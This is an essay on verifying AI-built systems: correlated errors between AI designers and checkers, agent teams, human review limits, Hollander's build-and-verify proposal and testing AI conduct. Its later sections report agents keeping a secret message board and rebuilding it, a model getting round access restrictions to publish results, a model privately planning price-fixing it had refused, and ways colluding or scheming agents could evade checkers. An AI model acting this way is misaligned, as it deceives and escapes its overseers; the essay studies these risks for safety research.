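AI reviewers also miss many errors. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 AI-written repairs to Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The best model, Opus 5.5, accepted 67 per cent of the wrong repairs at its low-effort setting and 45 per cent at high effort. Its reviews cost about nine cents each. Across all models and settings, only 9 per cent of reviews of correct repairs ended in rejection, so a rejection is informative even though an approval is weak evidence. The researchers also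 found that for 32 of the 55 wrong repairs, the original bug report may not require what the stricter test checks for. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what the software should do, which more effort by the reviewer cannot settle. Shen works for a company that develops a code-review tool.

How well AI can do each job depends largely on what feedback is available:

| Task | What shows whether the AI succeeded |
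|---|---|
| Reach a listed bucket | The simulator's coverage report, within minutes |
| Turn a sentence into a scenario | Measurements of what the vehicles did in the run |
| Find what failures have in common | Fresh runs with and without the suspected cause |
| Write a checker | Planted faults show some of what it misses, but not whether it demands the right thing |
| Draw up the coverage map | Very little, since a missing bucket produces no failed test |

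An agent can learn from thousands of failed attempts to reach a listed scenario, such as "motorcycle, 30 km/h, at night, on a wet road". If nobody has listed a blocked wheelchair ramp, the agent has no failed attempts to learn from, and the first feedback may be a complaint from someone stuck in the road.

Language models can still help with the map by suggesting dimensions that a team has forgotten. They should be good at this, because they were trained on far more laws, standards and accident reports than any engineer has read, but it is hard to measure how good. Checking whether a model's map includes past accidents doesn't prove much, because those accidents may have been in its training data. And if every carmaker uses the same few models, their maps may all have the same gaps. The agent that fills the buckets also should not have permission to edit the map, because it could then raise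 coverage by deleting an empty bucket instead of testing it.

### When the designer and the checker make the same mistakes

If an AI designer makes an error in 10 per cent of cases and an independent checker misses 10 per cent of those errors, 1 per cent of cases end in an undetected error. If the checker shares the designer's blind spots and misses 60 per cent of the errors, the figure is 6 per cent. That checker could still miss only 10 per cent of the faults that engineers plant to evaluate it, and the engineers would then estimate the rate of undetected errors at 1 per cent instead of 6 per cent.

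Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expresses this with a formula based on a model that the researchers Eckhardt and Lee developed for human programmers. Let b be the probability that the designer makes an error in a given situation, and m the probability that the checker misses it. Averaged over all situations, the share that ends in an undetected error is

average of b × average of m + covariance of b and m

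The covariance is positive if the checker tends to do badly in the same situations as the designer. This can happen even if the two have nothing in common, because some situations are hard for everyone. For example, suppose one situation in ten is hard, and b and m are both 55 per cent in hard situations and 5 per cent in the rest. Each averages 10 per cent, but 3.25 per cent of situations end in an undetected error, compared with 1 per cent if the covariance were zero. Shared training data can raise the covariance further, without any intention to evade the checker.

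The classic evidence is a 1986 experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson. Safety engineers had hoped that if several teams wrote the same program separately, a majority vote among the versions would override a mistake in any one of them. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it ran on a million random inputs. Although the students had not communicated, their versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if the failures were independent.

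In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They had 23 models from several companies each write the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. In a million further runs, at least two versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a certain size. Many versions mistakenly used the circle that passes through all three points, although a much smaller circle can contain them when they form a long, flat triangle. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in versions by different companies' models.

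Voting nevertheless helped. A single version failed on 387 inputs on average, while a group of three voting by majority failed on 131. But one very bad version accounts for more than half of the 387, and the other 47 versions averaged about 173. The groups of three that failed at all failed on about 416 inputs on average, which suggests that voting removed the unusual errors and left the shared error.

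*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably exceed 33 per cent too. More worryingly, more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If this continues, new models will make fewer mistakes, but a second model checking their work will catch a smaller share of them.

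### Different models and fixed rules

The simplest remedy is to use a different model for checking. In *Agentic AI systems are doing more and more work* (Oreskovic, 2026), the founder of Trustguard AI recommends separate AI systems for writing and checking. There is good evidence that this works better than having a model check itself. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that checking helped most when the two models came from different families, and very little when a model checked its own answers. More accurate models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers but were better at checking other families' answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and found that every model was more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models.

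These results are compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that the best models' errors are becoming more alike. A better checker catches more errors overall, but the errors it still misses are increasingly ones that every model misses.

Using different models also falls well short of making failures independent. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 programming problems and discarded programs that failed three basic tests. On average, 88 per cent of the remaining programs were fully correct, and voting among five of them raised this to 91 per cent. Groups of programs from different models achieved 44 per cent of the improvement expected from independent failures, and groups from a single model only 24 per cent. Changing the instructions or the programming language made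 less difference. Failures were even more alike on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, which verification engineers care about most. Even the most reliable pair of models did no better than the strongest model alone. The study used fairly old models, so its percentages may not apply to current ones.

Companies can choose a checker by measuring its errors instead of relying on its brand. Ghanem suggests comparing how often a checker misses the designer's own errors with how often it misses errors from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, while a checker that misses 60 per cent of the designer's errors and 10 per cent of the others has a ratio of 6. Older standards count a team from another company as independent, but if both companies use the same model, they may miss the same errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*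 (2026) proposes using the outputs of 38 models to estimate how differently they produce text. Groups of models chosen for this diversity agreed on the same wrong answer less often than equally capable groups.

Fixed rules offer a different kind of independence. A program that calculates whether two vehicles' outlines overlap shares no training data with a driving network, and it gives the same result every time. But it covers only the faults it was written to find. Suppose 6 per cent of designs still contain an error after an AI has checked them. A second AI that misses 80 per cent of these errors would leave 4.8 per cent of designs with an error. A rule-based checker that covers only half of the same errors, but catches 95 per cent of that half, would leave about 3.2 per cent, and almost all of the errors left would be of kinds the rules don't cover.

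An AI can also write the rules, which is often a good use of it because people can read the rules and test them on planted faults. But a fixed rule based on a misunderstood requirement is applied just as consistently as a correct one.

### Teams of agents

Companies increasingly divide large jobs among several AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) tested whether this makes the agents less careful. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager split it among eight programmers running on the same model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Catching that many among the 100 test patients costs at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents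 had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

Teams running on Claude Mythos Preview caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 1 and 5 points for two other Claude models. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A company therefore can't infer from one task how a team will do on another.

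The main cause in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility, in which each group member leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it missed patients, and less likely to try to fix it if they did. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points. The explanation worked less well for the news task.

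Asking the agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The best results came when the manager wrote a document on the system's safety requirements and one agent was responsible for safety, with permission to change any file. Although Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models, a carmaker that assigns perception, braking and remote assistance to separate checking agents should make one of them responsible for testing the whole car. Otherwise, each agent may report full coverage of its own part while nobody tests the parts together.

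### How much people can still review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

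Because the total more than tripled, these shares imply that people commented on about two thirds more changes than before, so they were not doing less work. But the number of changes that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

Quality did not obviously decline. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same or fell slightly, and AI-written changes were no more likely to need a quick repair. He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects and incidents. The company sells business software, where a customer may report a fault the next day and developers can fix it quickly. A rare fault in a braking system could stay hidden for millions of miles, so a low rate of reversed changes would be weak evidence that a car is safe.

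People cannot read the results of a million simulated runs, but they may be able to read a few hundred checkers and a list of coverage dimensions. Reviewing these is the best use of their time, because a wrong checker affects every run that uses it, and automatic feedback is weakest for this part of the work. Ghanem likewise argues that people should keep authority over the specification, and warns that a person who reads the AI's verdict first can no longer judge independently. An engineer reviewing a checker for school buses could first write down when the car should stop and when it may drive on, and then read the AI's version.

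The company can also measure how well its reviewers catch faults by mixing deliberately faulty checkers into their queue. If the reviewers approve 12 out of 20 faulty checkers, their approval of the others is weak evidence that those work, and the company needs to give the reviewers more time or fewer checkers to review.

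## 2025: the proposal that advanced AI should build and verify bounded machines

In July 2015 Hollander published *Verifying friendly AI*, a Foretellix blog post about verifying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least roughly as capable as people. It was written for engineers, most of whom had never heard of the subject. Hollander expected the danger to come from an AGI doing what people asked, which would make the failures spec bugs on a very large scale. For example, someone who asks an AGI to end cancer would have to add that killing everybody does not count, then that putting everybody in suspended animation does not count either, and the list of exceptions would never end.

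The post also describes a problem that car engineers don't have. An AGI would probably design a better AGI, which would design another. If engineers want all of them to have some property, such as obeying an order to stop, they have to establish it for machines that don't exist yet. Hollander assumed that this would take mathematical proof, said he lacked the background for it, and planned to contribute only indirectly, by working on cars and robots.

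Ten years later Hollander proposed a way around both problems. According to Foretellix's *The V&V method*, which summarises a 26-page paper, people should tell an AGI to build and verify a "machine-for-X" for most complex tasks, rather than tell it to do X. The machine is a bounded system separate from the AGI, such as a driverless car or a "machine" for curing cancer. It may not improve itself without control, and Hollander (2025) adds in the paper's abstract that every new version must go through the same verification. Engineers then need evidence about only one fixed version at a time. However, the rule doesn't apply to the AGI, so the 2015 problem of an AGI that designs its own successors remains.

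### From a request to a driverless car

Foretellix's *V&V takes on "Pacing the frontier"* (2026) points out that nobody can tell a leading AI model to drive a vehicle in San Francisco and expect it to work, because the request leaves out too much. Under the V&V method, a company would instead ask for a machine that drives people around San Francisco, and the work would begin with a specification. The example that follows uses Hollander's steps with invented details.

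The AGI drafts the operational design domain, the traffic rules and the acceptable level of risk. It also lists questions it can't settle, such as whether the car may brake hard enough to throw a standing passenger to the floor. People answer these questions and check the draft for mistakes, since even a capable AI may write a flawed one. *Specification Engineering*, a seminar report from the German computer-science centre Schloss Dagstuhl, warns that language models do not guarantee the quality of the specifications they write, and calls for new ways to validate those specifications.

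The AGI then designs the car, and AI agents generate scenarios, run them in simulation and measure coverage. When the car fails, the agents have to work out what to change. If the car hits a motorcycle that cut in at night and the specification required it to stop, the design is at fault. If the car waits on a wheelchair ramp and the specification does not mention ramps, people have to approve a new requirement. The agents then look for similar gaps, such as a car that waits in front of a fire station.

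Once coverage is high and new faults are rare, one group of agents writes a safety case and another attacks it. The first group might claim that the car avoids every avoidable crash in a cut-in, citing 40,000 runs. The second might reply that in all the night runs the simulator gave the car an exact list of nearby objects, so those runs did not test its cameras. The designers then have to repeat the night runs with camera images or limit the car to daytime. People read the case and the objections, then decide whether to release the car, with or without restrictions. If the company later wants the car to drive in snow, it has to repeat all the steps for the new version, though it can reuse most of the scenarios and checkers.

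All this is slower than letting the AGI drive, but the car is much easier to check than the AGI. Engineers can start the same version from the same state a million times. They also know what it can affect, because it controls the steering and brakes but has no access to things like bank accounts. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a related technique in which developers turn part of what an AI has learned into formally verified code. It calls this a form of capability reduction, because the code contains only some of the AI's knowledge. A physicist, for instance, could write a program that steers a rocket, but not one that recognises the physicist's mother as the physicist does. The limits on what a driverless car can do make it safer than an AGI, but it needs both kinds of knowledge, so it will probably still contain a trained network that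 nobody can read.

It is also unclear how much a bounded machine may learn. Foretellix rules out "radical" self-improvement, which seems to leave room for a car that remembers which streets are closed. If the car also adjusts its driving from experience, it gradually becomes a version that nobody has tested. Oxford AIGI, a research group on AI governance, argued in January 2026 that safety evaluations stop working when AI systems learn after release, because current practice is to freeze a model before evaluating it. One workable rule would let the car store facts but not change its neural network, and would require tests with false facts, such as an open street marked as closed.

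### A cancer treatment

In slides from 2025, Hollander returns to the cancer request, now phrased as "make sure nobody dies of cancer", and lists killing everybody as one of the bad shortcuts that repeated testing could remove. A checker that counts survivors would easily catch this, but a less extreme shortcut is harder to notice. In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 patients in each group, 200 patients on the old treatment die of cancer and 50 die of other causes. On the new treatment, 100 die of cancer and 170 die of other causes. The new treatment comes closer to meeting the request because it halves cancer deaths, but total deaths rise from 250 to 270. The specification has to cover all deaths, and probably pain and disability.

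Once the specification is right, the next step is simulation, and Foretellix gives fully virtual simulation a crucial role in the method. Car engineers can compare a simulated cut-in with a real one on a track in an afternoon. Nobody has a validated simulator of a cancer patient's whole body, let alone of everyone who might receive the treatment. Scientists can simulate parts of the problem, such as how a drug molecule fits a protein, but a drug that fits its target perfectly may still damage the heart. As with a car, a million simulated runs without a failure would put an upper bound on the failure rate only for the simulated patient.

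Real patients therefore have to supply much of the evidence, and there are far fewer of them than simulated runs. A coverage map with 20 types of tumour, 4 stages, 5 age groups, 3 levels of kidney function and 10 other common medicines has 12,000 buckets. A trial with 3,000 patients fills at most a quarter of them, with one patient in each. If none of the 3,000 dies from the treatment, the 3/n rule puts the risk of such a death below one in 1,000, which would still allow up to 1,000 deaths among a million patients. A two-year trial will also miss heart failure that the drug causes after ten years, and faster computers can't shorten the wait without an accurate simulator of ageing.

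The method does better on parts of the problem where the correct behaviour doesn't depend on unknown biology. *When is misalignment just a bug* describes a hypothetical medical AI that diagnoses patients, starts treatment and calls in a doctor when necessary. Cases with a doctor present were more severe in its training data, so it learned to be careful when a doctor is present instead of when the case is severe. If 490 of 1,000 cases are severe with a doctor present, 490 are mild without one, 10 are severe without one and 10 are mild with one, the wrong rule gives the right answer in 980. If testers cross severity with doctor presence and use 250 cases of each combination, it is right only half the time. They can run this test on recorded cases, because the checker only needs each case's severity.

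For problems with no good simulator, Hollander suggests starting to explore with very abstract simulation, in which an AI reasons step by step through what might happen. This could help find missing requirements. Hollander mentions a bridge to the Swedish city of Malmö whose planners did not anticipate that it would change how people travelled. An AI thinking through a cancer cure might similarly point out that more people would smoke. Such reasoning can add buckets to the coverage map but can't fill them, because the AI could not reliably say how many more people would smoke.

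The safety case for the treatment would therefore be much weaker than the one for the car. Decision-makers could still approve the treatment for patients with no good alternative and extend it to others as results come in, much as a robotaxi company starts in one city. Medicine already works much like this. An AGI could supply better candidate treatments and better-designed trials, but most of the wait for results would remain.

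### Whether checking keeps up with designing

Companies already use the V&V method to verify complex AI-based systems such as cars, and Hollander does not expect AI safety to be their reason for using it. Foretellix predicts that improving "AI workers", and later AGI, will take over steps of the existing process. An AI that writes scenarios today might write the whole test plan in a few years and later criticise the safety case. Verification would improve as the AI did, and people would still make the final decision.

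There is some evidence for this. AI already does well at steps where a tool can quickly check whether it succeeded, and it has made formal proof far less work. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person used consumer AI products to build a stack of verified layers in five weeks, from an application down to a chip design ready for the factory. The project started from empty repositories and a public library of mathematics. The strength of the verification differs from layer to layer, and most engineers could not do this yet, because the author had spent many years building systems for formal reasoning. But until recently, a project like this would have needed a large team.

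In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark conjectures that the share of a network's knowledge that people can extract as code grows with the network's intelligence. Cats know many things but can't program, and people can turn a modest part of what they know into software. An AI close to superintelligence might then export most of its skills as provably safe code. If true, the conjecture would help the V&V method a great deal, because the driving network could become a program that engineers can read. But cats and people are weak evidence for a trend, and today's most capable driving systems are trained networks.

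Hollander's slides also contain a reason for pessimism. They say that verification takes up a growing share of the work on AI-based machines, because AI makes it much easier to build something but the result is often faulty and harder to check. ELISA's *Applying AI to safety critical product development* (2026), a set of slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical products, gives an idea of the scale. A product comes with thousands of requirements, designs and test documents, and reviewers may have to compare any of them with any other. For n documents, the number of pairs is

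n(n − 1) / 2

which for 5,000 documents is about 12.5 million. An engineer who checked 1,000 pairs a day would need 12,500 working days. ELISA concludes that automation is necessary, and aims for an arrangement it calls "Human-over-AI-over-AI", in which one AI reviews another's work and people govern both.

The formula also suggests that whether AI verification keeps up with growing designs depends on whether their parts can be checked separately. Suppose that every year the number of parts in a typical design doubles, while AI cuts the work of checking each pair to a third. After four years there are 256 times as many pairs, and each takes 1/81 as much work to check, so the total work has roughly tripled. If engineers can instead check each part separately against a fixed interface, as they can for chips but not for end-to-end networks, there are only 16 times as many checks, and the total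 work falls to a fifth.

Whoever orders a machine-for-X can refuse a design that is too hard to check, an advantage that Hollander's summary does not stress. An AGI that can produce a hundred designs for a car could produce some with readable parts and simple interfaces, and the company could accept a slightly worse car because it is easier to check. Machines will become too complex to check only if people keep approving such designs, though companies under pressure may well do that. MIT Sloan reports, in an article on an economic model of AGI by Catalini, Hui and Wu, that people try to review AI-written code line by line, fall behind, and often see it released anyway.

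As AI speeds up the rest of the process, human decisions also take up a larger share of the time. Suppose checking a car takes 100 days, of which people spend 10 on decisions that only they may make. AI that does the rest ten times faster cuts the total to 19 days, and AI that does it a hundred times faster cuts it to about 11. After that, the company can save much more time only by giving people less time to decide. Foretellix argues that a human bottleneck is desirable, which is right as long as people spend the 10 days examining the evidence. If the safety case grows from 200 pages to 20,000 and they still have only 10 days, they will keep their veto but will mostly be approving a summary that an AI wrote.

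### An AI that follows the procedure

Hollander says the method relies on "aligned obedience", meaning the AGI follows the verification procedure and accepts a human refusal. Nobody knows how to guarantee this, and the proposal does not address how to. In 2015 Hollander had dismissed controlling an AGI with an off switch because the AGI would be too clever for that. A human veto over the machine has the same weakness if the AGI can release the machine without permission.

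Even if an AGI is obedient enough to follow the procedure, asking it directly for X is risky, because it can misunderstand what people want and they can ask for the wrong thing. The satellite receiver that called an air strike on its own user was following its instructions. The V&V method is mainly a defence against such honest mistakes, and a good one, because they show up in a simulator before they reach anybody. It is a much weaker defence against an AGI whose goals differ from those of the people using it.

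The agents also need an incentive to check honestly. Rewarding an agent whenever the machine is released encourages it to approve everything, while rewarding every objection encourages it to object to everything. Rewarding only faults that somebody else can reproduce in a fresh run works better. Even then, agents gain little by reporting a missing requirement, because people first have to agree that it is a fault. The designer could also plant easy faults for the checker to find. Foretellix admits that it has no full solution to these incentive problems.

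It also concedes that collusion between agents could make the whole proposal fail. Agents may not need to communicate, since related models tend to make the same mistakes. Foretellix recommends using different models and paraphrasing documents before the checker reads them. Paraphrasing would probably destroy a signal that a designer had hidden in its choice of words, but a signal in the design itself would survive.

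Foretellix recounts that OpenAI's agents also communicated in secret, using a message board they ran inside an internal software repository from early May 2026. OpenAI wiped the board in July without knowing that it existed, and the agents rebuilt it within days by another route. It went unnoticed for months because no checker looked for a channel of this kind. If designing and checking agents shared such a channel, the checking agents' criticism of the safety case would be of very little use.

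Several people asked Hollander how a method with no solution for scheming could be practical. He replied that scheming could in theory defeat any kind of oversight, but that this method produces simulation logs and a safety case, so people can easily inspect a few runs or request new ones, and a dishonest agent always risks exposure. That risk depends on how much the agent has to falsify. If it has falsified 1 per cent of the runs, 300 random inspections have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. But hiding a single fatal weakness may require falsifying only ten runs in a million, and 300 inspections would then have a 0.3 per cent chance of finding one.

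These ideas have had little public criticism. *Verification*, a list of posts on the forum LessWrong, shows one comment on the proposal, and that comment appears to be Hollander's own reply about scheming.

### Constitutional AI and iterated distillation and amplification

The V&V method checks what an AI builds. Hollander presents it as an addition to other proposals, several of which try to make the AI itself more trustworthy. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, developers write a set of principles. The model criticises and revises its own answers according to those principles and learns from the revisions, and AI judgements replace many of the human ratings.

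The two could work together, because a model that learns mainly from its own judgements can get steadily worse (model collapse). Hollander thinks simulation can supply an "external reality check". A model may judge its braking design harmless by every principle in its constitution, but a simulated crash can still show that the design is unsafe. The check is external only if somebody else built the simulator and the checker, or at least compared them with real cars.

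Iterated distillation and amplification, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed, starts with a person who can supervise a weak AI. In the amplification step, the person splits a hard problem among many copies of the AI and combines their answers. In the distillation step, developers train a single new AI to give the combined answer directly. The person then repeats the process with copies of the new AI. The hope is that the person never has to judge anything much harder than in the previous round. But an answer can be wrong even if each part is right. For example, one copy might design brakes for a dry road while another chooses tyres for a wet one. Foretellix says the V&V method would add tests of the full system and an efficient way to feed the results back.

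### Requests that are not machines, and competitors who test less

The V&V method needs a machine that people can separate from the AGI, and Foretellix admits that some requests don't involve one. A government might want an AGI to advise it during peace talks, with each answer depending on what the other side said that morning. The useful part is the AGI's general judgement, so there is no separate machine to freeze and test. Hollander answers that people may decide not to do such things. That would be safe, but it would mean giving up some of the most valuable uses of AGI, and people who don't accept the rule will pursue them anyway.

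Competition also shortens testing where the method does fit. If two carmakers both remove 5 per cent of the remaining risk each week through tests and repairs, the one that tests for 26 weeks releases a car with 26 per cent of the original risk. The one that tests for four weeks releases a car with 81 per cent, about three times as much, but reaches the market five months earlier. Foretellix accepts that urgency or competition may lead people to gamble dangerously on partial verification, but claims that the method would still help. This is plausible, because a team that always works on the largest known risk gets the most out of four weeks. But the method doesn't remove the competitive reason to stop then. In the car industry, approval rules and legal liability partly counter that pressure, but a completely new kind of machine might be subject to neither.

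Slow human approval does not slow the machine's actions, because people approve each version of the machine rather than each action. A car, for example, can brake in a tenth of a second without waiting for approval. Approval does cause delay when somebody needs a new machine at short notice, such as during an epidemic whose cases double every week. Hospitals could prepare by verifying a general vaccine-design system in advance, but people would then have approved something much less bounded than a single vaccine.

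### Whether general intelligence can have a specification

The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that safety engineering in its present form can cope with AGI. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026) is partly a reply to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who in 2021 called the rejection of safety practices from other fields one of the dumbest mistakes that a group of very smart people had ever made. A year later, Achiam urged researchers to write a proper specification, which he pictured as hundreds of pages setting out behaviours and acceptable errors for each area of use.

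From 2015 to 2021 Byrnes worked at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, which flew through the Sun's outer atmosphere. By Byrnes's account, such engineers know exactly what the device should do in every situation they care about, and what heat, vibration and radiation it will be exposed to. They have models that predict its performance from the properties of its components. Their tests produce a lot of data to compare with those predictions, because a device that passes for an unexpected reason may have a fault they don't understand. The solar instrument worked the first time, though nobody could test it in the Sun's atmosphere beforehand.

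Byrnes then imagines an AGI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have written a specification for running a cloud-computing business, because no such business existed. The AGI would be valuable because it does things nobody has thought of, so nobody can say in advance what it should be doing on a given day.

Byrnes argues against specifying only what the AGI must not do, such as break the law. He says an AGI that obeys the letter of the prohibitions will find loopholes however long the list is, while for one that obeys the spirit, "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages. The second claim goes too far, because a person of good will who has never thought about wheelchair ramps can still block one, and a written requirement would help. One commenter on the essay suggested an approach similar to listing prohibitions, based on the safety engineer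 Nancy Leveson's methods, in which engineers specify the outcomes they want to avoid and the states that could lead to them, without specifying every action.

Other readers proposed aiming for high reliability on much narrower tasks. Byrnes compared this to making a car reliable on a warm, dry indoor track at less than 10 km/h. The car can be 99.99 per cent reliable there and still fail immediately at high speed in cold rain. Engineers can predict how it will behave in the rain only if they understand how it works. Byrnes expects conditions in any safe test of an AGI to be very different from those when millions of AGIs act freely.

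The machine-for-X is an attempt to stay with tasks that do have a specification, even if an incomplete one. How far Byrnes's practices apply depends on the machine:

| Practice | Driverless car | Cancer drug | AGI that runs any company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know what it should do | Mostly, after years of added requirements | Mostly, once the goal includes all deaths and side effects | No |
| Know the conditions it will meet | Within its operational design domain | Within the approved group of patients | No |
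| Understand how it works | Partly, but not the trained network | Often only partly | No |
| Test it fully before wide release | Yes, with a few cars | Yes, in trials, except for late effects | Only in a much simpler world |

A driverless car falls short of Byrnes's standard too, mainly because nobody understands its network. Millions of tests and a gradual release partly make up for this. If one of the first hundred cars fails, the company can recall all of them. Engineers had only one attempt with the solar instrument, and might have only one with an AGI that could take power. For an AGI that runs companies, Hollander suggests verifying it for one kind of business at a time, such as vending machines or restaurants, but thinks this may prove too hard. It would also exclude the case Byrnes cares about, a business nobody has invented yet.

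Byrnes expects the enormous profits from fully autonomous companies to push developers towards building them. If he is right, bounded machines will make many products safer but won't prevent the most dangerous use of AGI. Even if everyone kept to bounded machines, the AGI designing them would have to be general enough to design both cars and cancer drugs. Nobody can write a full specification for that AGI either. The procedure limits it to submitting designs and test results instead of acting on the world, so people can examine a harmful design before it hurts anyone. But developers still need to know whether the AGI will keep to those limits when it could gain by breaking them, and a car that passes its tests is only indirect evidence that the AGI will.

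## 2026: testing the AI that does the designing

The build-and-verify proposal depends on an AI that doesn't invent its test results, and Hollander (2025) lists strategic deception among the remaining hard problems. In several 2026 posts, Hollander asks how far engineers could get by applying the same techniques to the AI itself. The system under test is then a language model, and the scenarios are situations in which it might lie, cheat or exceed its authority.

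### A coverage map for conduct

The dimensions for a car include the weather and the closing speed. For a model, Hollander suggests the type of temptation (such as profit, reputation or self-preservation), the model's role, what it knows, how serious the consequences are, what complicates the case, and which of the developer's written principles applies. Another post adds who gave the instruction. If each of the first six dimensions has five values, there are 15,625 possible combinations but only 375 pairs of values. Hollander would start with single values or pairs and choose everything else at random.

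Developers first use the map for training. Anthropic found that showing Claude examples of good behaviour barely helped, but training it on its written principles and on stories about AIs reasoning through hard choices cut misaligned behaviour to less than a third of its earlier level. Hollander builds on this finding by having developers write a few such stories for each bucket, train the model on them and record its evaluation results by bucket. When the model fails, they write more stories about the wider area around the failure and test again.

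The model then goes through reinforcement learning on long tasks, which could undo some of this. For example, running a business well sometimes requires withholding information or choosing when to announce it, and a model rewarded for profit may learn to deceive as well. Developers therefore evaluate every bucket again afterwards. If some buckets have got worse, they try to repair the finished model, though Hollander leaves open whether this is possible. If it isn't, they have to go back to the version saved before the reinforcement learning, fix the problem there and repeat the training, which is expensive.

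Hollander illustrates the results with three buckets. The numbers are invented:

| Temptation | Role of the AI | Coverage | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Chief executive | 23% | 0.5% |
| Self-preservation | Assistant | 100% | 1.1% |
| Reputation | Researcher | 95% | 5.2% |

Coverage here is the number of runs in a bucket divided by the number planned. If the plan was 1,000 runs per bucket, the researcher failed about 49 times in 950 runs and clearly needs repair. The chief executive has the lowest failure rate, but that rate is based on about one failure in 230 runs. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 2 per cent, nearly twice the assistant's measured rate, so the next batch of tests should include many more chief executive runs.

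Foretellix acknowledges that AI companies already find failures, retrain and test again. It sees the explicit map as the new part, because the map lets developers use one failure to add dimensions and checkers, and shows them which situations nobody has tested. It also suggests ways to make the loop more efficient, such as splitting training into phases to catch problems earlier.

Hollander argues by analogy with cars and has no measurements from a model trained this way. The analogy is weakest for an AI that runs a company. Each scenario would have to simulate months of business with competitors, regulators and a board, and every new line of business could add dimensions that nobody has listed. Checkers would also have to judge matters of degree, such as whether the AI hid too much. *When is misalignment just a bug* cites a business simulation in which a Claude model refused in writing to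 join a price-fixing scheme but privately planned to match the cartel's prices. A checker that read only the model's messages to the other companies would have passed the model.

The AI policy researcher David Manheim objected that coverage is largely unnecessary if a developer relies on giving the model a good character, since nobody expects chief executives to become more ethical with experience. He made an exception for reinforcement learning, which could damage the character after the developer has trained it. Hollander replied that coverage is meant to find where the character training worked and where it silently failed. An instruction to have good character does not mention price-fixing, so relying on character leaves more situations in which nobody has checked what the model does. This is a good argument for testing such a model widely, but it does not show that repairing the model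 bucket by bucket improves its character, because the model may learn only what its developers look for.

### The Model Spec and an incident at OpenAI

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec, along with a set of tests. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the tests, which use 596 short conversations to cover 225 clauses of the document. Another model grades each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the response passes if the median grade is 6 or 7. GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 87 per cent of the tests. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the overall scores too seriously, because the scores do not reflect how important or common each situation is.

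Four months later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described failures that the company's existing evaluations had missed. In one case, OpenAI had told a model to share its results only inside the company, but participants in the public benchmark it was working on were asked to publish theirs. The model got around the restrictions on outside access and published the results.

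The Model Spec already covered this conflict. An explicit instruction from the user takes priority over text found in the task, although a user can sometimes implicitly give such text authority. If the instructions are unclear, the model should also ask before taking an irreversible action. Hollander counted the public tests for these clauses and found 47 for the general clause on the chain of command, about 18 times the average. There were none for the clause on implicit authority, which decided this case, the four clauses on side effects, or the two on asking before an irreversible action.

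The count covers only the public tests. Guo and Wolfe write that these contain only text conversations, and that OpenAI uses internal evaluations for models that act as agents. Those evaluations are not public and may have covered the clauses missing from the public tests. OpenAI's own account shows that they did not catch the failure, but outsiders cannot tell whether they had no tests for those clauses or had tests that were too easy. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that developers should describe how they make models follow their published rules and report how well the models do so. A table of internal tests for each clause would be a simple start.

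OpenAI used the failures to build new evaluations and added a monitor that examines a model's whole sequence of actions. It then tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of cases where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

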